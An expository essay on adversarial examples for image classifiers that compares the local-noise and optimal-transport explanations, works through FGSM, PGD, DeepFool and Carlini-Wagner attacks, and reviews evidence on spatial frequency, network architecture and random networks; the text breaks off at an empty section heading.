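# Interpreting adversarial examples: exploitation of local noise or transport between data distributions

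## Adversarial perturbations and two ways to read them

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those values, chosen to make the classifier return the wrong label, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a computed pattern too faint for people to notice could change a network's prediction at will. Networks with a different number of layers or different training images also misclassified many of the same altered images.

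More than a decade of work has not solved the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 3% of its range. Networks built to resist attack do better, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli judge that they still fall far short of human vision.

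Researchers disagree about what such a perturbation is. On the local account, it exploits fine detail or flaws in the network's behaviour near the input that have no meaning for the class. On the transport account, a suitably trained network has no such flaws to exploit, so the smallest perturbation that changes its decision moves the image part of the way along the path that turns one class of images into the other with the least total movement.

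### The nearest input that changes the decision

Take a classifier that chooses between two classes. It computes a score $f(x)$ for each input $x$ and picks one class if the score is positive, the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $f(x)=0$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the adversarial perturbation of $x$ as the smallest change $r$ that alters the decision:

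$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign} f(x+r) \neq \operatorname{sign} f(x).$$

As a toy example, suppose images have two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the score $f(x) = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 0.4$ is positive for bright images and negative for dark ones, which puts them in different classes. The image (0.9, 0.7) scores 0.7. The input gradient lists how fast the score rises as each pixel brightens, and here it is (0.6, 0.8) at every image. A saliency map displays the absolute values of the gradient as a picture, which people use to see which pixels matter most to a decision. The shortest path to the boundary between the classes goes in the direction opposite the gradient. It darkens the pixels by 0.42 and 0.56 and reaches (0.48, 0.14), where the score is zero.

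The length of that walk, 0.7, equals the score because the gradient in the example has length 1. If the score function were ten times as steep, the score at the same image would be 7, but the boundary would still be 0.7 away. In a deep network the gradient also changes from place to place, so a walk against the gradient at $x$ may not lead to the nearest point of the boundary.

Which perturbation is shortest depends on how distance is measured, and most of the literature uses the L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. In the toy case the L2-nearest boundary point is (0.48, 0.14), but the L∞-nearest is (0.4, 0.2), which darkens both pixels by exactly 0.5. The two norms differ much more on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).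 Shifting every value by 8/255, the usual L∞ limit for this dataset, gives an L2 length of about 1.74. Turning one value from fully off to fully on gives an L2 length of only 1, but an L∞ size about 32 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use an L0 distance, which counts the altered pixels. They note that none of these measures matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

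Many researchers set a budget ε, the largest perturbation size they allow in a stated norm, and ask whether any perturbation within it changes the label. This is equivalent to asking whether the nearest input with a different label lies within ε of the original. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that keep their correct label under every such perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice people run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count can only overstate robustness, because a better attack might find perturbations that the others missed.

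The definition doesn't require the altered image to look like the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the phenomenon as interesting because the nearest misclassified input is often so close that the two pictures look identical. This is a discovery about ordinary networks and doesn't follow from the definition. A classifier whose nearest boundary point was a half-finished picture of the other class would also satisfy the definition, and the transport account depends on this possibility.

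### Four ways to search

Deep networks have no closed formula for the nearest boundary point, so attackers search for it. Four methods recur throughout the experimental literature.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

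Here $L$ is the loss, which training minimizes and which is large when the classifier is wrong. Every pixel changes by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. On the two-pixel image, both pixels darken equally, and ε = 0.5 is just enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 made a simple linear classifier err on 99.9% of test images and a neural network on 89.4%, though people could still read the digits easily. On photographs, a budget of 0.007 could be enough, which is about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The step uses the sign of the gradient because the budget limits the L∞ norm. Under an L2 budget, the best single step follows the gradient itself, and work on transport and attacks also calls that version "FGSM".

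Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker changes the input slightly to increase the loss, recomputes the gradient, and pulls the input back within the budget whenever the change exceeds it. Because the search can get stuck, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from random points within the budget. They ran it from 100,000 starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from perturbed inputs instead of the originals.

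FGSM and PGD work within a given limit on the size of the perturbation, while DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It replaces the classifier by its tangent at the current point, which turns the problem into the toy case above. It then moves to where the tangent predicts the boundary, and repeats both steps until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure the point crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not claim that the result is always the true minimum, but it is far shorter than what FGSM gives. On GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that gap arises because the comparison is in L2, whereas FGSM spreads its change over all pixels to suit L∞.

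The Carlini-Wagner attack also aims at a short perturbation, by minimising a sum:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta).$$

The term $g$ measures how far the network's score for the attacker's chosen class falls below the highest of the other scores, and it has no further effect once the chosen class has the highest score. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation short and making it succeed. The attacker tunes $c$ by trial, with up to 10,000 small steps for each value. The attack is slow, but Carlini and Wagner report that it always found an adversarial example on networks protected by defensive distillation, a then-prominent defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A weak attack therefore makes a network look robust, and a sloppy one can produce a perturbation that is longer or stranger than the shortest one that would succeed.

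### Fine and coarse changes

None of these norms registers how a change is arranged across the picture. Take a plain grey image of 4 × 4 pixels, all at brightness 0.5, and alter it in two ways:

```
   shading              checkerboard
0.6 0.6 0.4 0.4        0.6 0.4 0.6 0.4
0.6 0.6 0.4 0.4        0.4 0.6 0.4 0.6
0.6 0.6 0.4 0.4        0.6 0.4 0.6 0.4
0.6 0.6 0.4 0.4        0.4 0.6 0.4 0.6
```

Both changes have L∞ size 0.1 and L2 length 0.4, but they differ in spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. The shading goes through one cycle of light and dark from left to right, while the checkerboard goes through two in each direction, the most that four pixels can hold. Blurring the images by averaging each 2 × 2 corner block leaves the shading unchanged but removes the checkerboard, leaving a uniform grey.

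The Fourier transform represents any image or perturbation as a sum of waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. Smooth shading and large shapes are mostly low-frequency, while sharp edges and pixel noise also contain high frequencies. We can therefore measure what share of a perturbation's energy lies in each frequency band.

### Moving one class onto another

The second set of terms comes from a problem about moving earth. Suppose you have heaps of sand to move into hollows of the same total volume. The work of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each heap to each hollow, and an optimal transport plan is one that takes the least total work.

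For classification, each grain of sand is a whole image, a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The heaps are the images of one class and the hollows are the images of the other. With $n$ images $x_i$ in one class and $n$ images $z_j$ in the other, a plan is a table of non-negative numbers $\Pi_{ij}$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, \|x_i - z_j\|,$$

where every row and every column adds up to $1/n$, so that each image sends out and receives its full share. If each image has a single partner, the plan is a transport map.

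Two points on each side are enough to show why the answer is global. Put class A at (0, 0) and (4, 3), and class B at (4, 0) and (4, 8). The point of B nearest to (4, 3) is (4, 0), only 3 away. But pairing those two leaves (0, 0) to travel 8.9 to the remaining point, for a total of 11.9. The optimal plan pairs (0, 0) with (4, 0) and (4, 3) with (4, 8), at 4 + 5 = 9. An image's partner depends on where all the other images are, and it need not be the closest member of the other class. (A separate line of work, by Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, uses the same mathematics to move brightness between pixels within one image, which has nothing to do with transport between classes.)

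### Where the contrast comes from

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, begin from the local account. They describe adversarial examples as a sign that deep networks are vulnerable to "small local noise", and they blame the networks' steepness, because nothing limits how much the output of an ordinary, unconstrained network can change when its input moves a little. They propose a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than the distance its input moves. They train it with the hKR loss, which is derived from the optimal transport problem between the two classes and adds a penalty for narrow classification margins. They suggested that an attack on a network trained this way moves an image along the path towards its partner in the other class, as far as the decision boundary. At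 that stage, they based this suggestion on experiments with all four of the attacks above.

A second paper, *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet et al., 2022), gives a sharper result. It proves that for a function that minimises the loss exactly, the input gradient at almost every image lies along the line to that image's partner. If the classes are also cleanly separated and the margin is suitably small, a step of length $|f(x)|$ down that line reaches the boundary at the nearest adversarial example, as in the two-pixel case. The paper concludes that attacks on these networks no longer exploit local noise and instead correspond to "the global solution of a transportation problem". The proofs apply to exact minimisers, which trained networks only approximate.

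In the same paper, Serrurier and colleagues hold that the boundaries of ordinary networks are locally flawed and stray far from the boundary an ideal classifier would draw. In their view, the gradient points towards the flaw, which makes the saliency map look noisy. But they infer the flaw from the networks' vulnerability to attack, which the flaw is meant to explain, so the local account needs better support than this passage gives it. It can draw on earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues, who traced the vulnerability to many tiny changes that add up across thousands of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues offer a third account, which attributes the vulnerability to geometry. They argue that the set of images a network confidently assigns to any one class fills so much of image space that every picture lies close to it.

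### Three meanings of "local"

"Local" can describe at least three different properties of a perturbation, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. A perturbation may be local because the altered image lies close to the original in input space, because the change stays within a patch of neighbouring pixels, or because it consists of fine, high-frequency detail. The grey 4 × 4 image is enough to distinguish these three properties.

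| Change to the grey image | L2 length | L∞ size | Confined to a patch? | Spatial frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shading, ±0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | no | low |
| Checkerboard, ±0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | no | high |
| One pixel, +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | all, equally |
| Checkerboard, ±0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | no | high |

The faint shading is close to the original image, but it is neither confined to a small area nor high in frequency. The strong checkerboard has the highest possible frequency but is far from the original. Confinement and frequency are not fully independent, because a change to a single pixel contains every frequency equally, and a patch must be fairly large and soft-edged to be low in frequency. The pixels a perturbation changes can also be few without being close together. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, for example, gradually shrinks the set of pixels it may change but does not require the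 remaining pixels to be adjacent.

When Serrurier and colleagues write of local noise, "noise" suggests high frequency, and their reference to flawed boundaries suggests that "local" means close in input space, not confined to a patch of the image. Their opposite term, "global", instead concerns what determines the direction of the attack. On the local account, that would be the network's behaviour close to the input, whereas on the transport account it would be the whole of both classes, because they determine which image each one is paired with.

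A perturbation's small size therefore doesn't show which reading is correct. The shortest attack on a transport-trained network also ends, by definition, at the nearest point across the boundary, and it may be short if the image started close to that boundary. Frequency is better evidence, though still indirect. A coarse perturbation fits badly with the idea that attacks exploit fine detail, but it doesn't necessarily point towards the image's partner. Checking that requires computing the partner and comparing its direction from the image with the direction of the perturbation.

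The two accounts also concern different networks. Serrurier and colleagues apply the local-noise account to unconstrained networks and the transport account to networks trained with their own loss, so both could be right. The accounts would conflict only if they disagreed about the same network, for example if a transport-trained network in practice still changed its prediction in response to meaningless detail, or if the perturbations that fool an ordinary network carried real information about the other class.

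## Why networks respond to fine detail: the case for the local account

The local account is much stronger if we have reasons besides the attacks themselves to expect flaws in ordinary networks. Researchers have looked for such reasons in the arithmetic of a linear score, image detail that people cannot see, the layers of image networks, and untrained networks.

### Small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get the score $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes that score by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel then contributes $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the total shift is

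$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total shift grows with the number of pixels.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear classifier gives each one a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who changes each value by up to 8/255 can shift the score by 0.96. If the image scored 0.5, changes about half that size would be enough to change its class. When random noise moves each value up or down by 8/255 instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.017.

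The sum alone doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will succeed, because the contributions of an ordinary picture can add up too. If all 3,072 weights are +0.01, the classifier separates bright images from dark ones. Brightening every value by 0.4 raises the score by 12.3, and an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can undo less than a tenth of that. If the weights instead alternate between +0.01 and -0.01 like a checkerboard, most photographs score close to zero, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness and their contributions nearly cancel. The attacker can still shift the score by 0.96. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition that a small perturbation is enough when $|w^\top x|$ is much smaller than the length of $w$. The attack therefore needs the smallest perturbation when the weights match patterns that are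 faint in natural images, and fine detail is an obvious candidate.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbing the images with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation they used is exactly the worst one for a linear classifier, and it looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

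The same researchers argue that deep networks, though not linear, come close because engineers favour components that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. As they moved one digit along the FGSM direction, the scores for the ten classes changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, since the group still erred on 91.1% of attacked digits, so the quirks of individual networks are not the main cause. A simple network whose confidence falls as the input gets further from a stored pattern erred on 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

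*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly. Many networks divide input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They don't, and the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. I think that conclusion is too strong, because the number of crossings doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one. The effects of many small pixel changes will still add up if the gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction.

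The linear explanation also only partly fits the local account. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the starting point, so a pattern that fools the network on one image has a good chance of working on another. They deny that adversarial examples sit in small pockets scattered through input space. The linear explanation supports the claim that attacks use meaningless detail, but it counts against the claim that each attack exploits a flaw close to one image.

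### Detail that people cannot see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for direct evidence that networks use fine detail. They computed the Fourier transform of CIFAR-10 images and split each transform at a radius of 12 around the lowest frequency. The frequencies inside the radius form a picture that looks almost identical to the original, and the rest form one in which people can see hardly anything. They display eight test images for which a standard network, ResNet-18, correctly labeled the original and the nearly invisible picture but mislabeled the one that looks normal.

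If deleting the high frequencies changes the predicted label, the deletion is an adversarial perturbation. Wang and colleagues deduce that no network of this kind can be both correct on such an image and robust at any budget larger than the deleted part. The deduction is sound, but the deleted part may exceed the budgets attackers normally use. Wang and colleagues also selected the eight images and don't report how many others behave the same way.

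Another experiment in the paper points the other way. Wang and colleagues trained one network on only the low-frequency pictures and another on only the high-frequency ones, then tested both on intact images. The first reached 75.2% accuracy and the second 10.0%, the same as guessing. The second network had learned to label 98% of its training pictures, but what it learned did not carry over. The test is harsh on this network because intact images contain strong low-frequency patterns that were absent from its training. The result gives no support to the idea that networks could rely mainly on fine detail, but it doesn't prove that fine detail is useless for telling the classes apart.

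They also tried to remove the dependence on fine detail without retraining the network. They smoothed the first layer's filters by mixing each weight with its neighbours, which weakens the response to high frequencies.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, with strongest smoothing | 63.1% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% |

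Smoothing makes a network slightly less vulnerable to adversarial examples, but most of the vulnerability remains, and accuracy on ordinary inputs falls a great deal. Smoothing is a crude intervention because it doesn't change the later layers.

Wang and colleagues argue that the high frequencies in an image contain fine detail that people can't perceive but that can predict the class, both in the training set and in new images. If so, a perturbation could look meaningless to us and still alter real evidence about the class.

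### What the layers contribute

Most image networks rely on convolution, which slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 weights, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that small filters push a network towards fine detail. Like the single grey pixel, a pattern confined to a few pixels necessarily contains a wide range of frequencies, so a small filter can't respond to smooth shading alone. Ortega Caro and colleagues prove a version of their claim for linear networks and extend it to other networks with experiments.

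In their most telling experiment, they hid a signal in the data. Each CIFAR-10 class received its own pattern, confined to low, medium or high frequencies, and they added it to every training and test image of that class. Without the pattern, the linear networks they tested reach 35% to 41% accuracy, so a much higher figure means that the network found the pattern. These are the results for networks with three hidden layers:

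| Type of layer | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Convolution with image-wide filters | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small filters, different weights at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolution with small filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

Every network learned the low-frequency pattern, but only convolutional networks with small filters used the others well. Small filters with different weights at each position did much worse, so sharing weights across the image matters as well as filter size. Depth matters too, because convolutional networks with small filters and one hidden layer reached only 53.6% on the high-frequency pattern.

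The perturbations that fooled these networks followed a similar trend, with more high-frequency energy where the filters were small. On MNIST the difference disappeared, which Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute to the lack of useful fine detail in handwritten digits. The architecture favours fine detail, but the data must also contain fine detail that helps to predict the class. What a network learns is fairly loosely related to how an attack looks, with a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.50 between the two spectra.

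The bias doesn't explain why the networks are vulnerable. Ortega Caro and colleagues also attacked vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and use almost no convolution. The perturbations had lower frequencies, but the attacks still succeeded on at least 99.7% of test images for every architecture in the study. Convolution with small filters seems to influence what kind of perturbation works but to have little effect on whether one exists.

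Pooling layers add another source of fine detail, this time in the input gradient. These layers shrink an image by replacing each small block of values with one value, and max-pooling keeps the largest. To compute the gradient, software works backwards from the score. At a max-pooling layer, it must assign the whole gradient to the pixel that had the largest value and nothing to its neighbours, while average-pooling divides the gradient equally:

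```
max-pooling      average-pooling
  1   0            0.25  0.25
  0   0            0.25  0.25
```

The pattern on the left produces speckle when it is repeated over the whole image. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the gradient at each layer of a ResNet-50 and found a jump in high-frequency power at every max-pooling step between its blocks. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made the gradients smoother. Convolution layers that skip pixels as they slide can also add high-frequency power, as max-pooling does. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same trend, so at least part of the speckle comes from the network's design rather than the images.

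Muzellec and colleagues filtered out the gradient's high frequencies to get better explanations, then checked whether the resulting maps picked out the pixels that mattered. Their main score is high when restoring the top-ranked pixels first quickly raises the class probability and deleting them first quickly lowers it. On 1,280 photographs, filtering raised the score of plain saliency maps from 0.18 to 0.28. It raised the score of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, from 0.23 to 0.37. Filtering did not improve every method, and a second measure of accuracy barely changed. They had also chosen the cut-off frequency to maximise the main score, though on different photographs.

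Muzellec and colleagues also found that the filtered gradient predicts the network's output after a small change to the image almost as well as the full gradient does. They infer that the high frequencies are uninformative and "can be considered as noise". But an attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$. When $\delta$ is small, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x)^\top \delta$. If $\delta$ contains only high frequencies, the filtered gradient predicts no change, while the full gradient may predict a large one. An attacker can therefore use frequencies that are noise in an explanation, and this is about the best mechanism the local account has. However, Muzellec and colleagues did not attack any networks, and they only suggest that filtering gradients during training might improve robustness.

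Gradients may exaggerate fine variation even in a network without pooling. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the output fluctuates as the input changes, not spatial frequency within the image. Suppose the score along some line is $\sin t + 0.05 \sin 100t$, a large wave with a tiny ripple on it. The slope is $\cos t + 5\cos 100t$, so the ripple contributes up to five times as much to the slope as the wave does. An attacker who follows the slope will mostly follow the ripple, which can change the score by at most 0.1. The ripple could make a saliency map useless, but it can flip the label only if the image was already near the decision boundary.

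### Networks that nobody has trained

Two recent papers study networks that have not been trained on any data. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and it divides inputs into classes arbitrarily. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Amit Daniely and Idan Mehalel, proves that such convolutional networks nearly always have adversarial examples. For any fixed input $x$ whose values lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the network's decision with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights. The length of the step depends on the architecture and does not grow with the number of input values, $N$. If most of these values are not close to zero, the perturbation is therefore of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$, which becomes a smaller fraction of the input as $N$ grows.

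The core of the proof is short. Suppose that the score at $x$ is positive and at most $a$, that the gradient there has length at least $C$, and that the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ anywhere within a distance of $2a/C$. The gradient's length then stays above $2C/3$ throughout that region. If we walk a distance of $2a/C$ and always head straight downhill, the score falls by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

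so its sign must change. Most of the work goes into showing that random convolutional networks meet these conditions with high probability. The third condition says that the network is nearly linear around the input, which brings us back to Goodfellow and colleagues.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step after each layer), which excludes ReLU, a very common choice. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen much, and enough channels (the separate values stored at each position). A colour photograph has only three channels, and a typical ResNet expands them to 64 in its first layer, so it isn't clear that the theorem covers ordinary image networks. The theorem doesn't give values for its constants, so we can't calculate a distance for any particular network.

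Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, covers ReLU networks of fixed depth, and allows any depth and width if the activation is odd, meaning that it satisfies $\sigma(-t) = -\sigma(t)$. The proof applies one rotation to the channel values at every position of the input. Because the first layer is random, no rotated version of the input is special, and with an odd activation the network puts half of the versions in each class. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to the border between two such halves. For odd activations, this gives an adversarial example within

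$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\,\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$$

of the input, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$. Here $d$ is the number of input channels, and $\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm, which never exceeds the L2 length and is often much smaller.

For a probability of 95%, τ must be about 10.9. With 1,000 channels, that guarantees an adversarial example within 34% of the input's L2 length, and within about 1% for a typical input with at least as many positions as channels. With four channels, the guaranteed distance is at least 3.8 times the input's length. A guarantee that loose is useless, because reversing the sign of every value flips the decision at only twice the length. The result is impressive for inputs with many channels but has almost no bearing on photographs, which have few.

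Even so, the theorems imply that small adversarial perturbations can exist without any movement between data distributions. An optimal transport plan between two classes depends on the images in both classes. A random network's weights don't depend on any images, so its gradient contains no information about which image is paired with which. Drawing new weights would give a different gradient at the same image, although the transport plan would be unchanged. The perturbation would point towards an image's partner only by chance. This doesn't refute the transport account, which applies to networks trained with a particular loss.

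It is less clear whether results about random weights apply to trained ones. Some evidence suggests they do. Muzellec and colleagues found speckled gradients both before and after training, and Daniely cites other researchers' proofs that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples. Ordinary training also leaves networks vulnerable. But training can still change a great deal, since adversarial training makes the same kind of architecture far more resistant, and Ortega Caro and colleagues found that the kind of perturbation depends on the dataset. We can't tell from the theorems whether an attack that fools a trained network exploits leftover randomness or something the network learned.

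### Are ordinary decision boundaries flawed?

To call a boundary flawed, we need a better one to compare it with. The natural standard is the Bayes classifier, which chooses the more probable class at every input and so makes the fewest errors possible. Nobody knows it for photographs, but we can sometimes write it down for artificial data.

A two-pixel example shows what a flaw would look like. Suppose the true class depends only on whether the first value is positive, and the second value is zero in every image. A learned score of $x_1 + 10x_2$ labels every image correctly. At (0.5, 0), however, lowering the second value by slightly more than 0.05 flips the learned label without changing the true class. The true boundary is 0.5 away, ten times as far. The second value never varied in the data, so nothing in training corrected its large weight. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* analyses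 this kind of mismatch between learned and true linear classifiers.

Even an ideal classifier can have a boundary close to typical inputs. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) studies two classes that form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres. The Bayes classifier has a flat boundary between them and, if the classes are equally common, is also the best possible classifier under L2 attack. For example, if each cloud has 3,072 dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and each centre is 2 units from the boundary, the Bayes classifier is right 97.7% of the time. The noise alone gives a typical input a length of about 55, yet a move of 2 units, less than 4% of that length, is enough to make the classifier err on about half of all inputs. The shortest move that causes an error runs parallel to the line joining the two centres.

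Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on data for which the ideal classifier is perfect and robust. The two classes lie on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, and a third sphere halfway between them would separate them without error. The networks made very few errors but still had errors close to typical points, so their boundaries departed from the ideal. Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit, for any model, on how far away the nearest error can be on average, given the overall error rate. Their networks came close to that limit, so no classifier with the same error rate could have kept its errors much further away. The networks' flaw was therefore that they made any errors at all, and the geometry of the space explains why those errors were so close to typical points.

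For photographs, the best substitute for an ideal classifier is a human viewer, who gives the same label before and after a shift of 8/255. By that standard, the boundaries of ordinary networks are badly flawed. But the Bayes classifier would use any detail that predicts the label, including detail people can't see. If photographs contain enough of that detail, the Bayes boundary could also lie close to ordinary images, as it does for the bell-shaped clouds, and some of these apparent flaws would be correct uses of the data.

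## Which spatial frequencies adversarial perturbations use

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call it a misconception that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high-frequency detail, a testable claim that often accompanies the local account. They argue that researchers assumed the perturbations must be fine detail because people can't see them, and that the early success of defences that blurred images seemed to confirm this.

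### Two measurements

To find the spectrum of a perturbation, we subtract the original image from the altered one, apply the Fourier transform and record the strength of each wave. Averaging over many images removes what is peculiar to single images. Some researchers instead use the cosine transform, which represents an image with cosine waves alone and serves the same purpose here.

Whether a spectrum counts as high-frequency depends on the comparison. Natural images hold most of their energy in low frequencies. Random noise that is independent at every pixel has the same average strength at all frequencies, so it contains far more fine detail than a photograph. A two-dimensional image also has many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones. If "low" means the lower half of the range both horizontally and vertically, only a quarter of the waves are low-frequency. A perturbation with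 a flat spectrum then has 75% of its energy in high frequencies, so it can be described as both evenly spread and mostly high-frequency.

A sensitivity map needs no attack. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, add one wave at a time to each test image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + r\, v\, U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a striped pattern with a single frequency and an L2 norm of 1, $v$ sets the norm of the change, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. The map shows the network's error rate at each frequency when the pattern is not fitted to the image. The spectrum of a perturbation instead shows which frequencies an attack uses when it can follow the gradient.

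### A flat spectrum

Yin and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The perturbations that fooled the ordinary network had roughly equal strength at all frequencies, so they contained more high-frequency energy than natural images do. Against the adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and had a spectrum much like that of natural images.

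The sensitivity maps for CIFAR-10 fit this result. With waves of length 4, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network far more resistant to high frequencies and slightly less resistant to the lowest. In a related test with random noise of length 8 confined to a narrow band around the lowest frequency, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

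*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which uses wavelets, seems at first to contradict the flat spectrum. It splits each image into a smooth half, a, and a detailed half, d, then splits every part the same way twice more, giving eight bands. For each band, it computes the cosine similarity between the original and the attacked image, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and treats low similarity as a sign of a strong perturbation. Similarity is lowest in the bands daa and dad. The abstract places the perturbations in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, but the conclusion places them in the low-frequency parts of high-frequency bands.

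The puzzle largely disappears once the bands are in the right order. Each split keeps only every second value, which reverses the order of frequencies within the detailed half. Take the fastest possible alternation, +1, −1, +1, −1. The difference within each pair is 2, so the detailed half is the constant sequence 2, 2, and the next split files it under "smooth". The bands whose labels begin with da therefore hold the highest frequencies in the image. Here are the average similarities over three datasets, four networks, and both FGSM and PGD, sorted by actual frequency:

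| Band, from lowest to highest frequency | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.971 |
| add | 0.939 |
| ada | 0.899 |
| dda | 0.851 |
| ddd | 0.770 |
| dad | 0.692 |
| daa | 0.647 |

The similarity falls steadily, with no special band in the middle. (The order assumes that the first letter stands for the first split. One of the paper's captions implies the opposite, but then the band d would have a lower similarity than either of its own halves, which makes little sense.)

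Even this steady fall doesn't mean that the perturbations are strongest at high frequencies. If the perturbation in a band is at right angles to the image's own content there, the similarity is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+p^2}},$$

where $s$ is the length of the image's content in that band and $p$ is the length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 1 gives a similarity of 0.9998 where the image has length 50, but only 0.71 where it has length 1. Because photographs have little content at high frequencies, a flat perturbation would produce the same kind of decline. The wavelet measurements are therefore compatible with the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues found.

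### The dataset matters

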